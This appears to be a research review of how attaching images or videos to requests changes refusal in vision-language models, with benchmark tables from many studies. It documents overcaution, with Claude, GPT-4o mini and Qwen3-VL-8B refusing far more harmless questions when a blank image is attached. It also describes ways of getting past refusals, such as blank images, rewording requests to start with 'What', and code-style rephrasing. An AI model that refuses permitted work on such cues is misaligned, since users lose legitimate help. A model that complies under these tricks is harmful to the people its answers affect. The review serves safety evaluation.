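Results for fraud and similar offences vary more. Financial crime had the largest rise in MiniGPT-v2 but one of the smaller ones in LLaVA, and deception ranked highest for Claude but lowest for Flash-Lite. Only Pantazopoulos and colleagues' scenarios include unlicensed advice, so there is no usable evidence on whether models lose more refusal on it than on violent crime.

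### Do categories with less safety training lose more?

One possible explanation for the differences is that developers give some subjects less attention in text-only safety training, leaving weaker refusals that visual training or an image can easily remove. None of these studies reports how many safety examples on each subject the backbones were trained on. The closest substitute for that count is how often the backbone answers harmful requests in each category.

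Vicuna gave the most harmful answers on financial crime, privacy and violence, and the blank image raised LLaVA's ASR by more in those three categories than in the other two. This pattern is consistent with the explanation, but it could also arise because percentages near 50% move more easily than percentages near zero.

Converting the total change from Vicuna to LLaVA with a blank image into z-scores removes this advantage. The change is then 0.86 for privacy, 0.84 for violence, 0.67 for self-harm, 0.64 for animal abuse and 0.53 for financial crime. The category in which Vicuna was weakest changed least, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Chance could account for many of these small differences, but they don't support the explanation.

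Llama-2-Chat's results are harder to interpret because it gave only one harmful answer across 750 plain-text requests, which is too few to reveal weak categories. Yet MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, had an ASR of 47% for financial crime and 16% for self-harm. Llama-2-Chat may have refused financial requests by a narrower margin, which would fit the explanation. Researchers could check this by adding the same adversarial sentence to every request and seeing which categories fail first. A stronger test would be to leave one subject out of a backbone's safety tuning before visual training, because this would directly change the amount of safety training.

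The ASR for self-harm may also be low because the judge in HADES counted only harmful answers. A model that stops refusing a request about self-harm might respond with sympathy and advice to seek help, which would count as safe, whereas a direct answer to a request about theft is more likely to be harmful. Applying Pantazopoulos and colleagues' "neutral" label to the HADES answers would show whether the VLMs still refused requests about self-harm or answered them safely.

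## Do newer open models still refuse less?

Most open models from 2025 and 2026 refuse directly harmful requests about as often with a blank image as without one. Li and colleagues tested ten such models in their 2026 study of safety neurons. A blank image clearly lowered refusal in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in the other six. The largest drop was 7.4 points, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 28 points on HADES and 55 on VLSafe.

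These results concern only the attachment gap. No known test measures the tuning gap in the Qwen and InternVL models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether they still refuse less than their backbones.

### Ten models with and without an image

Li and colleagues took 370 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and 102 from HarmBench. They kept the text of each request fixed and ran it under eight conditions: with no image, a white square, random noise, a random everyday photograph from COCO, a harmful picture that fits the request, or the request itself drawn as an image in each of three lettering styles. The white square, the noise and the photograph are uninformative, so each gives an attachment gap.

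GPT-4o labelled every answer as a refusal or as compliance. Only answers with substantive harmful content counted as compliance, so evasive non-answers and warnings without harmful details counted as refusals. Liu and colleagues also counted every safe answer as a refusal in their LLaVA results, which makes the two studies easier to compare.

The table shows refusal rates in per cent and attachment gaps in percentage points.

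| Model | Text only | Blank image | Everyday photograph | Gap, blank image | Gap, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | −10.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
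| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | −3.7 | −5.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 7.4 | 1.9 |

With a blank image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 26 fewer of the 472 requests, and a simple 95% interval for its gap is about 1 to 10 percentage points. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 35 fewer, with an interval of about 2 to 13 points. Chance is also unlikely to explain the negative gaps of Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-31B. The other six gaps are 1.5 points or less and could all be due to chance. Results with random noise were within about two points of those with the blank image for every model.

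The ten gaps for the blank image average 0.1 points because losses in some models cancel gains in others. Someone who wants to know how an image affects a particular model has to test that model.

Among Qwen models of similar size, the newer generations refused more requests. With a blank image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 85.2% of requests, Qwen3-VL-8B 98.5% and Qwen3.5-9B 98.3%. Refusal rates for plain text without an image also rose, from 90.7% to 97.0% and then 99.6%.

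All ten models refused more often with an everyday photograph than with a blank image. Li and colleagues don't comment on this pattern, and it may have little to do with safety. A model that sees a photograph of a kitchen beside a request for malware might reply that the two are unrelated, and the judge would probably count that as a refusal. The same models also declined harmless questions more often with a photograph than with a blank image, which fits this explanation.

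Images that carry information still weakened refusal in some models. A harmful picture that matched the request lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate to 76.9% and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's to 67.8%. In about half the cases where the picture made the Qwen model comply, its answer mentioned the image first. InternVL3.5-8B was more sensitive to text in the image. Its refusal rate fell from 92.3% to about 82% when the image repeated the request as text, even though the text prompt stayed the same.

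*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 313 harmful questions with and without an unrelated photograph. Adding the photograph lowered the share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 0% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 6.7% to 4.8% in Gemma-3-4B. The share rose from 8.6% to 10.9% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but that is a difference of seven answers and could easily be chance. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or below 1.3%.

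### Do easy requests hide a remaining gap?

Li and colleagues kept a request only if at least eight of ten models refused it as plain text. They discarded 520 of the 992 requests that had passed an earlier quality check. At least three models had therefore complied with each of these 520 requests, more than half the total, before anyone added an image. The average refusal rate on the remaining requests was 92.6%. If that average comes from the same ten models, their average refusal rate on all 992 requests was at most about 81%. Some of the discarded requests may have been mild, since MM-SafetyBench also covers professional advice.

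This selection could bias the attachment gap in either direction. Choosing requests because models refuse them as text inflates the text-only refusal rate, which exaggerates any loss when an image is added. But it also leaves mostly requests that the models refuse by a wide margin, so a moderate weakening of refusal changes few answers.

Easy requests can't be the whole explanation for the small gaps. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98% of VLSafe's questions as text, so they were at least as easy for it as these requests were for most newer models, yet adding a blank image still lowered its refusal rate by 55 points. Measured in z-scores, the blank image also lowered refusal less in the newer models, by 0.28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.24 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, compared with 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES and 2.2 on VLSafe.

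Even so, a small shift would matter more on harder requests. If a blank image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal by the same 0.28 in z-scores on requests that it refuses 66% of the time as text, the gap would be about 11 points instead of 5.5. For the strictest models, the test gives only a very rough estimate of the shift. Qwen3.5-9B complied with 2 requests as text and 8 with a blank image. That shift of 0.5 is larger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, but it is based on so few answers that the true shift could be close to zero.

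The requests in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* are harder in this sense. They ask for things like fake news, scam emails and sexual stories, and the researchers did not choose them based on whether models refuse them. This table shows the refusal rates of some of the models on harmful requests, in percent.

| Model | Text only | With a meme | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.9 | 9.6 | 46.3 |
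| LLaVA-1.6-7B (Vicuna) | 50.0 | 11.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.8 | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 81.9 | 58.3 | 23.6 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 82.5 | 68.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90.2 | 79.5 | 10.7 |

The Qwen and InternVL models refused more than the LLaVA models under both conditions, but all of them refused less with a meme. These drops aren't attachment gaps, because GPT-4o wrote each request to go with its meme.

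A smaller test in the same study comes closer to measuring an attachment gap. The researchers combined 514 of the requests with generated pictures sampled at random from MM-SafetyBench, so the pictures had harmful themes but did not necessarily fit the request. Refusal fell from 65.6% to 30.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.2% to 54.1% in InternVL2.5-8B, but only from 51.6% to 48.6% in InternVL2.5-4B.

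With harder requests, a shift as small as the one from a blank image would have produced a drop of only about 11 points, so harder requests alone don't explain Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 35-point drop. The pictures' harmful themes probably account for much of the rest. Still, the size of the drop is a good reason not to conclude from the blank-image figures that this model now handles images safely.

Qwen3-VL-8B also refuses less on other test sets. It refused at least 97% of Li and colleagues' requests with no image or an uninformative one, but *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports refusal rates of 78.0%, 88.8% and 45.7% on three sets of harmful questions about images. Those questions refer to the images, so the figures don't show how an uninformative image would affect refusal. A general safety instruction in the system prompt raised the lowest rate to 97.0%, so the model can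 apparently recognise most requests in that set as harmful but often doesn't refuse them by default.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested models in several languages and found that attacks pairing openly harmful text with an image succeeded 47.2% of the time on average. This suggests far less refusal than in most of Li and colleagues' results, where refusal rates were above 90%, although the mix of languages may explain part of the difference.

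On the same benchmark, progress between Qwen generations is uneven when the harm is mainly in the image. With pictures that contain no words, the attack success rate hardly changed, at 21.3% for Qwen2-VL, 22.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 20.4% for Qwen3-VL. With harmful words in the image, it was 43.6% for Qwen2-VL and 42.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, then fell to 31.5% for Qwen3-VL.

### What changed in the training?

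Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) write in *Seeing the Threat* that LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 got their safety mainly from their language models, while Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL began to include safety training after the visual stage. This is a brief remark in an introduction, so it is weak evidence about what each developer did. But such a change could be enough to explain the smaller attachment gaps, since fine-tuning on VLGuard alone nearly eliminated LLaVA-1.5's gap on VLSafe.

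Other changes could have had similar effects. If developers mix more text into the visual stage, including some refusals, the model is still trained to refuse while it learns about images. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, preference training with images made LLaVA-style models refuse more of both kinds of request. Newer backbones may also refuse more to begin with.

Comparisons of released models can't separate these explanations, because each new generation also has a different backbone and image encoder. Results also vary with model size within a generation. With a blank image, the attachment gap for Qwen3-VL was −10.0 points at 2 billion parameters, −1.5 at 8 billion and 0.8 at 32 billion. Unless the developers trained the three sizes very differently, the training recipe alone doesn't determine whether an image raises or lowers refusal.

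Ren and colleagues also compared four models on requests with images designed to provoke harmful answers. They separated full compliance from partial refusals and from answers that didn't follow the instruction. The AdvBench images contain small alterations meant to make a model comply, while the FigStep images show the harmful request as text.

| Model | Full compliance, AdvBench | Full compliance, FigStep | Instruction not followed, FigStep |
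|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19% | 48% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 9% | 4% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 2% | 22% | 2% |

On AdvBench, all three newer models complied less often than LLaVA-1.5. On FigStep, however, Qwen2.5-VL complied most often of the four. Ren and colleagues argue that models resist this kind of attack better when they can read text in images. InternVL2.5's result fits that view, but Qwen2.5-VL's does not, since it also reads such text well. A model must be able to read a harmful request in an image either to refuse it or to carry it out.

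Llama 3.2 Vision's low compliance on FigStep is also weak evidence of safety, because the model mostly failed to follow the instruction. Ren and colleagues report that it often mistook harmless requests for attempts to identify a person. When they asked it what text an image contained, it replied that it could not provide personal identity. Counting only harmful answers would make this confusion look like safety.

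### Could Llama 3.2 Vision have no tuning gap?

A developer can prevent a tuning gap by freezing the language model's weights and training only the image encoder and added cross-attention layers, which bring image features into the language model. Without an image, the added layers have no features to process, so the model answers text-only prompts exactly as its backbone does.

If Meta kept Llama 3.2 Vision's language weights frozen in this way through every stage of training, then A and B are equal and the tuning gap is zero. Comparing the two on text would test only whether the researchers had used the same prompt format and settings for both. Any loss of refusal would appear in the attachment gap.

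Frozen weights might also keep the attachment gap small. MiniGPT-4, whose developers froze its language model, lost much less refusal with a blank image than MiniGPT-v2 did. *SafeMT* (2025) replaced MM-SafetyBench's pictures with detailed written descriptions, which made every tested model safer except the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. That result would fit the same explanation.

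This is only indirect evidence. The pictures in MM-SafetyBench contain much of the harmful content, so the test compares two ways of presenting the same content and doesn't show how an uninformative image affects refusal. The model may also have looked safe with pictures because it misunderstood them, as it did in Ren and colleagues' tests. Testing openly harmful requests with a blank image would be far more informative.

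### Where are the backbone comparisons?

We found no published test that compares Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3 with Qwen3-VL, or a recent InternVL model with its Qwen backbone on the same harmful text. *SafeBench* comes closest by comparing Qwen2-7B with the VLMs built on it, but those VLMs also received matching pictures, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the pictures.

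Without the backbone's refusal rate (A), the VLM's own rate on text (B) still sets an upper limit on the tuning gap. A backbone can't refuse more than 100% of requests, so

A − B ≤ 100 − B

Li and colleagues class six models as adapted from an existing language model. On the study's 472 requests, the limit is 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, 3.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 7.7 for InternVL3.5-8B, 9.1 for InternVL3.5-14B, 9.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 14.4 for Qwen3-VL-2B.

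These limits are low partly because of how the researchers chose the requests. A request that all six backbones would refuse, but that three of the VLMs answered because of visual training, would reveal a tuning gap. Li and colleagues would have discarded it because too few VLMs refused it as text. The meme benchmark's requests did not go through such a filter, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 74.8% of them as text. Its tuning gap there could be as large as 25 points, but it could also be zero or negative.

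Measuring the tuning gap for each of the six VLMs would not take much more work. Li and colleagues must already have the VLMs' text-only answers to all 992 requests, because they used those answers to choose the final 472. They would still need to run the backbones on the full set and apply the same judge.

Choosing the right backbone would be the difficult part. If the later Qwen models started from a pre-trained model, as Qwen-VL-Chat did, the chat version of Qwen3 would be the wrong baseline for Qwen3-VL-8B. The pre-trained model wouldn't be a useful baseline either, since it may have had little safety tuning to lose. For a VLM built this way, most of the refusal comes from safety training after the visual stage, so the tuning gap as defined here could even be strongly negative.

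A natively multimodal model is trained on images and text together from the start, so it never had a finished text-only version whose refusals visual training could weaken. Li and colleagues put both versions of Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking in this group. The GLM model fits poorly because its developers built it on GLM-4-9B-0414, a text-only model with released weights, so researchers could compare the two on text. If the classification is right for the other three, they have no earlier text-only weights to test. A text-only model from the same company would differ in its data and safety tuning as well as in whether it was trained on images. To isolate the effect of the images, a developer would have to train a second model from scratch on the same text without them, then give both models the same safety tuning.

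A model trained on images and text together can still refuse at a different rate when an image is attached. Gemma-4-31B, for example, refused more requests with a blank image than without one.

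## Why do some recent models refuse more when an image is attached?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of a set of harmless but sensitive questions when it received them as text alone, and 63% when a blank white image was attached. Zhang and colleagues found similarly large increases in three of the four commercial models they tested and in one open model. In two other open models, the same image made harmful answers much more common. The mere presence of an image therefore seems to make some models more cautious, but nobody has shown how this behavior arose.

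### The same questions with and without a blank image

Zhang and colleagues tested four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and seven open models, from LLaVA-1.5-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B. They added no safety filter of their own and used no system prompt in the main tests.

The tests used four sets of 100 requests. The neutral set contains ordinary instructions. The borderline set, from OR-Bench, contains harmless questions that look harmful. The third set contains harmless questions on the same topics as the harmful ones in another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The fourth contains harmful questions from OR-Bench, whose developers built them in the same way as the borderline ones.

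Each question serves as its own control, and McNemar's test makes use of this. A model can refuse a question both times, neither time, only with the image or only without it. The test ignores the first two outcomes because they show no change. If the image had no effect, each remaining question would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the two-sided p-value is

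p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1. For example, Claude answered 18 requests harmfully as text but not with the image, and it answered none harmfully only with the image. The p-value is 2/2¹⁸, or about 0.000008.

### Which requests do the models treat differently?

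The table shows percentages without and with the blank image. The first three columns are refusal rates on harmless requests, and the last is the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful ones.

| Model | Neutral | Borderline | JailbreakBench topics | Harmful, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 | 11 → 5 |
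| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 | 14 → 13 |

With the image attached, Claude and GPT-4o mini refused more of the questions that already looked risky, but no more of the neutral requests. The extra refusals also appeared in the broader sample of ten categories described earlier. Flash-Lite, by contrast, also refused 13 percentage points more of the neutral requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

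Some refusals might have nothing to do with safety. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes safety refusals from refusals made because the image doesn't show what the model needs to answer. A reply like "I can't see anything in this image" might count as a refusal in Zhang and colleagues' test, which only separates refusals from answers. But such replies should be at least as common on neutral requests, so they can't explain the results for Claude and GPT-4o mini. They could explain part of Flash-Lite's rise in refusals.

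The image also reduced harmful answers by 5 to 18 points in the three affected models. The evidence is weakest for GPT-4o mini, where all five changes went in the same direction but p is 0.063. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* describes a less strict version of the test, called mid-p, which would give a p of 0.031.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Zhang and colleagues calculate the ratio at which the costs and benefits balance:

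k* = (1 − π)/π × (rise in harmless refusals)/(fall in harmful answers)

π is the share of requests that are harmful. If π is 1%, Claude's ratio is 99 × 51/18, or about 280. A harmful answer would then have to be about 280 times as bad as a needless refusal for the image's effect to be a net benefit. For GPT-4o mini, the ratio is about 670.

These ratios are probably far too high, because the formula treats every harmless request as borderline. Most real requests are presumably more like the neutral ones, for which Claude's refusal rate did not change. If only 2% of harmless requests were borderline (an invented figure), Claude's ratio would fall to about 6. The researchers do not judge whether the trade-off is good or bad overall.

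### Does it matter which image it is?

In a second round, the team added a line drawing of a rabbit. They also repeated the blank-image test, this time telling the model in a system message that the image was a placeholder it should ignore. The table shows refusal rates on the borderline questions, in per cent.

| Model | Text only | Line drawing | Blank image | Blank image, told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
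| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 44 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 63 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 25 | 14 | 47 |

The drawing also raised refusal in the same three models, so the increase isn't caused by the image being blank. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase with the drawing was not statistically significant when the team repeated the test. The instruction reduced the increases by only 6 to 12 points.

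The size of the increase still depended on the kind of image. With Flash-Lite, a black image led to 22 more refusals than a white one of the same size, and no question was refused only with the white image. Compared with a blank image of the same shape, an image of a typed caption about a mountain landscape raised the refusal rate by 30 points in Flash-Lite and 28 points in Claude. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate varied by no more than eight points across ten images that differed in size, shape, colour and content.

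A single file could have its own peculiarity, so the researchers repeated the comparison of drawings and captions with three files of each kind, and the differences between kinds held up. They could not repeat the colour comparison this way because two plain black images of the same size are identical files. They did not test natural photographs or complex scenes.

### Can the mention of an image have the same effect?

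Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the blank image but refused 47% of the questions when a system message told it to disregard that image. A follow-up experiment used no image at all and changed only the system message.

| System message | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| "Respond to the text of the request" | 24% |
| The same, plus a statement that any attached file is a placeholder | 40% |
| The same, with "image" in place of "file" | 39% |

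A plain instruction accounted for 10 points of the increase, and the statement about a nonexistent attachment accounted for another 16. The word "image" made no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to the claim that there is an attachment, but any odd statement about the user's message might make it more cautious. An equally odd sentence on another subject would have tested this.

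In Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model with the large increase, the image itself mattered more than the system message's mention of an image. The model refused 51% of the borderline questions with neither the image nor the mention, 59% with only the mention, 81% with only the image and 79% with both. Adding the image thus raised refusal by 30 points without the mention and by 20 points with it.

### Is it the extra input, or the provider's filters?

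An image adds tokens to the input, and models might refuse more when the input is longer. Qwen3-VL-8B is well suited to testing this because it converts larger images into more tokens. The researchers gave it blank images of three sizes. For comparison, they repeated a neutral filler sentence until the text had grown by about the same number of tokens. With neither an image nor filler, the model refused 54% of the questions.

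| Tokens added | Refusals with extra text | Refusals with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Extra text never raised the refusal rate above the original 54%, so input length does not explain the increase. Larger images did lead to more refusals, and the same trend appeared in a separate run with white, grey and black images.

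Commercial services may also check requests with filters that users cannot see. To test for this, the team ran one open model, Gemma-3-12B, both on their own computers and through a commercial host. A blank image raised refusal from 5% to 12% on their own computers and from 6% to 13% through the host. The host made almost no difference for this model, but the image's effect was small in both cases, and the test can't show what happens inside Anthropic's, Google's or OpenAI's services. Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence that refusal can rise without filters, because its refusal rate rose by about 30 points on the team's own computers, where there was no filter.

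### Open models change in both directions

The next table covers all seven open models, again with percentages before and after adding a blank image.

| Model | Borderline questions refused | Harmful requests, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72 → 80 | 2 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 → 13 | not reported |
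| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B's increase in refusals remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The team chose this model for most of the follow-up experiments because it had the largest effect in an initial scan of five models. Choosing a model this way tends to exaggerate its effect, but the team measured increases of 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate runs.

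LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often with a blank image attached, as the team had expected from Wei and colleagues' results. All 39 requests whose result changed went from no harmful answer to a harmful one. In one example, the model was asked for help with phishing. Its text-only answer began by warning that this was illegal and unethical, while its answer with the blank image began by presenting a detailed guide. Both answers went on to help, so the image sometimes removed a warning from an answer that was already compliant. Some of the 39-point rise may therefore reflect more harmful answers rather than fewer refusals.

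Mistral's Pixtral-12B had 37 changes towards harmful answers and 4 away from them. Pixtral and Qwen3-VL-8B are both open models but moved in opposite directions on the same set-up, so the direction of change doesn't divide cleanly between open and commercial models.

Even within one model, the effect can depend on how the user phrases the request. Qwen3-VL-8B gave so few harmful answers to OR-Bench's requests that an image could hardly reduce them further, so the team switched to 100 requests from HarmBench and also rewrote them in ways known to get around refusals. With a blank image, the ASR fell from 17% to 7% for plain requests and from 52% to 40% for requests in set-theory notation. For requests written as computer code, it rose from 63% to 73%, though that rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

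The ten plain requests behind the first drop show one way an image can help. When given the requests as text, the model first refused but then provided the harmful material anyway, whereas with the image it refused and stopped there.

### Does refusing more mean judging better?

A zero or negative attachment gap on harmful requests does not show that a model can still recognise harm. In an invented example, a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones as text, but 98% and 80% with an image attached. The attachment gap on harmful requests is zero, yet d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, falls from 2.9 to 1.2.

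Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give a useful example from text. They ran 13 language models with eight kinds of system prompt and calculated d′ together with a second quantity, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(refusal rate on harmful requests) + z(refusal rate on harmless requests)]

A lower c means that the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful. All 13 models had a lower c with prompts that told them to refuse unsafe requests than with prompts that told them to answer directly. Differences in d′ between kinds of prompt were smaller and varied from model to model. The prompts therefore mainly changed how readily the models refused.

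The same calculation works for Zhang and colleagues' results if every harmful request that didn't get a harmful answer counts as a refusal. This is an approximation, because some of those responses were probably evasive or incomplete rather than refusals. The table covers the six models that changed most. It uses Gupta and Tanwisuth's correction for rates of 0% or 100%, which adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total.

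| Model | d′, text → blank image | c, text → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.06 → 2.25 | 0.13 → −1.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.68 → 2.27 | −0.18 → −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.41 → 2.01 | 0.00 → −0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.89 → 1.27 | −1.02 → −1.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.75 → 1.10 | 0.83 → 1.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.59 → 1.27 | 0.47 → 1.33 |

The criterion fell in the first four models and rose in the last two. No change in d′ exceeds its margin of error, which is roughly 0.7 to 1.1. But d′ fell in five of the six models, so the image may also have made them somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

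Researchers dispute whether an image hides the harm in a request. If that were the main effect in LLaVA, d′ should have dropped sharply. Most of the change was instead in the criterion, which fits better with a model that still tells harmful requests from harmless ones but has become more willing to answer both. With only 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, though, a moderate drop in the model's ability to tell them apart could easily go unnoticed.

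The same caution applies to the results of the ten newer models described earlier. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, refuses more harmful requests when an image is attached. This could be because it judges harm better or because it has a lower threshold for refusing any request. We can't tell which, because Li and colleagues' published results don't include refusal rates for harmless questions with a blank image.

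### A sensible precaution?

People may attach images to risky requests more often than to harmless ones. If so, it would make sense for a model to refuse more readily when it receives an image. This would lower its criterion without changing its d′, which is roughly what happened with Claude.

The bell-curve model behind d′ also gives a rough estimate of how much riskier such requests would have to be. An ideal decision-maker refuses once the odds of harm pass a certain level. If the odds of harm are higher for requests with images, the natural logarithm of the factor by which they rise equals the drop in c × d′. This factor is about 30 for Claude, 7 for GPT-4o mini and 3 for Flash-Lite. Claude's figure is especially uncertain because it depends on how one handles a perfect score, but a factor of 30 would be a surprisingly strong link between images and harm.

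Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the models' behaviour changes with details unrelated to risk. A model that was cautious for this reason should react equally to any uninformative image, but colour, size and content each affected at least one model. It should also become less cautious when told in a system message that the image is a placeholder.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Attackers do hide harmful instructions in images as written text, so extra caution about an image of a caption could be reasonable, even if the caption describes a mountain. A model may also be right not to trust a message telling it to ignore an attachment. Caution is a less plausible explanation for the effect of a blank image's size, which changed Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate by 16 points.

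### A side effect of safety training?

Safety tuning can make a model refuse more when an image is attached. As described earlier, two models refused harmless instructions with a white image more often after training on VLGuard. The developers of the commercial models may have trained them on many refusals of requests with images, but they haven't published enough about their data for anyone to check.

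In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) show that such training can easily link refusal to irrelevant words. In VLGuard, more than 80% of the safe instructions begin with "what", while "share" appears only at the start of unsafe ones. A version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on this data refused nearly all of VLGuard's harmful instructions. When the researchers reworded these instructions to begin with "What", the model complied with 29% on the first attempt and more than half within three attempts. Rewording them without "What" did not work. Starting a harmless question with "Share" could make the model refuse it.

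These experiments varied words, not images. But a model that can learn to refuse because of a single word could also learn to refuse because of an attached image, if refusals were common enough in its training examples with images.

The three Qwen generations also fit this explanation. The blank image raised refusal of borderline questions by 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B and 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neither of which is significant, but by 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. As with other comparisons of released models, the difference may not be due to safety training.

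*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes what this might look like inside a model. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini calculated a refusal direction from text by taking the difference between the average hidden states of refused and accepted requests. They then asked Gemma 3 to describe safe and unsafe pictures, and its hidden states leaned towards refusal for both. When they subtracted the average hidden state for plain images in random colours, the safe pictures moved towards acceptance, while the unsafe ones stayed on the refusal side. Even an image without content seems to push the model's hidden states towards refusal.

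The study does not show that this push makes a model refuse harmless questions. The model was the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 12-billion-parameter version's refusal rate on borderline questions rose only 9 points when a blank image was attached.

Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour a shortcut because the models react to a superficial feature that doesn't reliably indicate harm. This describes the results well, but the behaviour could still be a side effect of safety training, since the models could have learned the shortcut there. The researchers could only observe the models' inputs and outputs or, for the open models, compare finished releases. They say they can't separate the effects of safety training from those of other training changes, or establish how often real users attach images to harmful requests. The companies that run these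 models could check both, because they have the training data and usage records.

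## Do video assistants lose refusal too?

Most open video assistants refuse harmful requests less often when the requests come with a harmful video. In a test of six models, the average refusal rate fell from 77% with text alone to 53% with the video. Some of that drop probably comes from what the videos show, and the presence of a video may explain the rest. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested between 6 and 24 video assistants each, but none tested the language models these assistants were built from, so they don't measure the tuning gap for video models.

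### How does a video reach the language backbone?

A video assistant first samples frames from the video, usually at even intervals. It then usually processes each frame as it would a still image, as *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. The language model receives the vectors for all the frames and the user's text as one sequence. Models such as Qwen2.5-VL accept both images and video.

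If each frame becomes k vectors, N frames add N × k vectors to the input. Suppose k is 200 and the request has 30 tokens (both numbers are invented). Text then makes up 13% of the input with one frame, 2% with eight and 0.2% with 64. If the mere presence of non-text input weakens refusal, a blank video might weaken it more than a blank image does.

### Harmful requests with a blank video

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, gave video assistants 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, each with a blank video. This is measurement C, the VLM with an uninformative input attached. They counted refusals by keyword matching and also had a language model judge whether each answer was harmful. They give results for all of their 23 models except InternVL2.5-78B.

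| Model | Refused | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *Closed models* | | |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 1% |
| *Open models* | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 2% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 88% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85% | 2% |
| TPO-7B | 77% | 15% |
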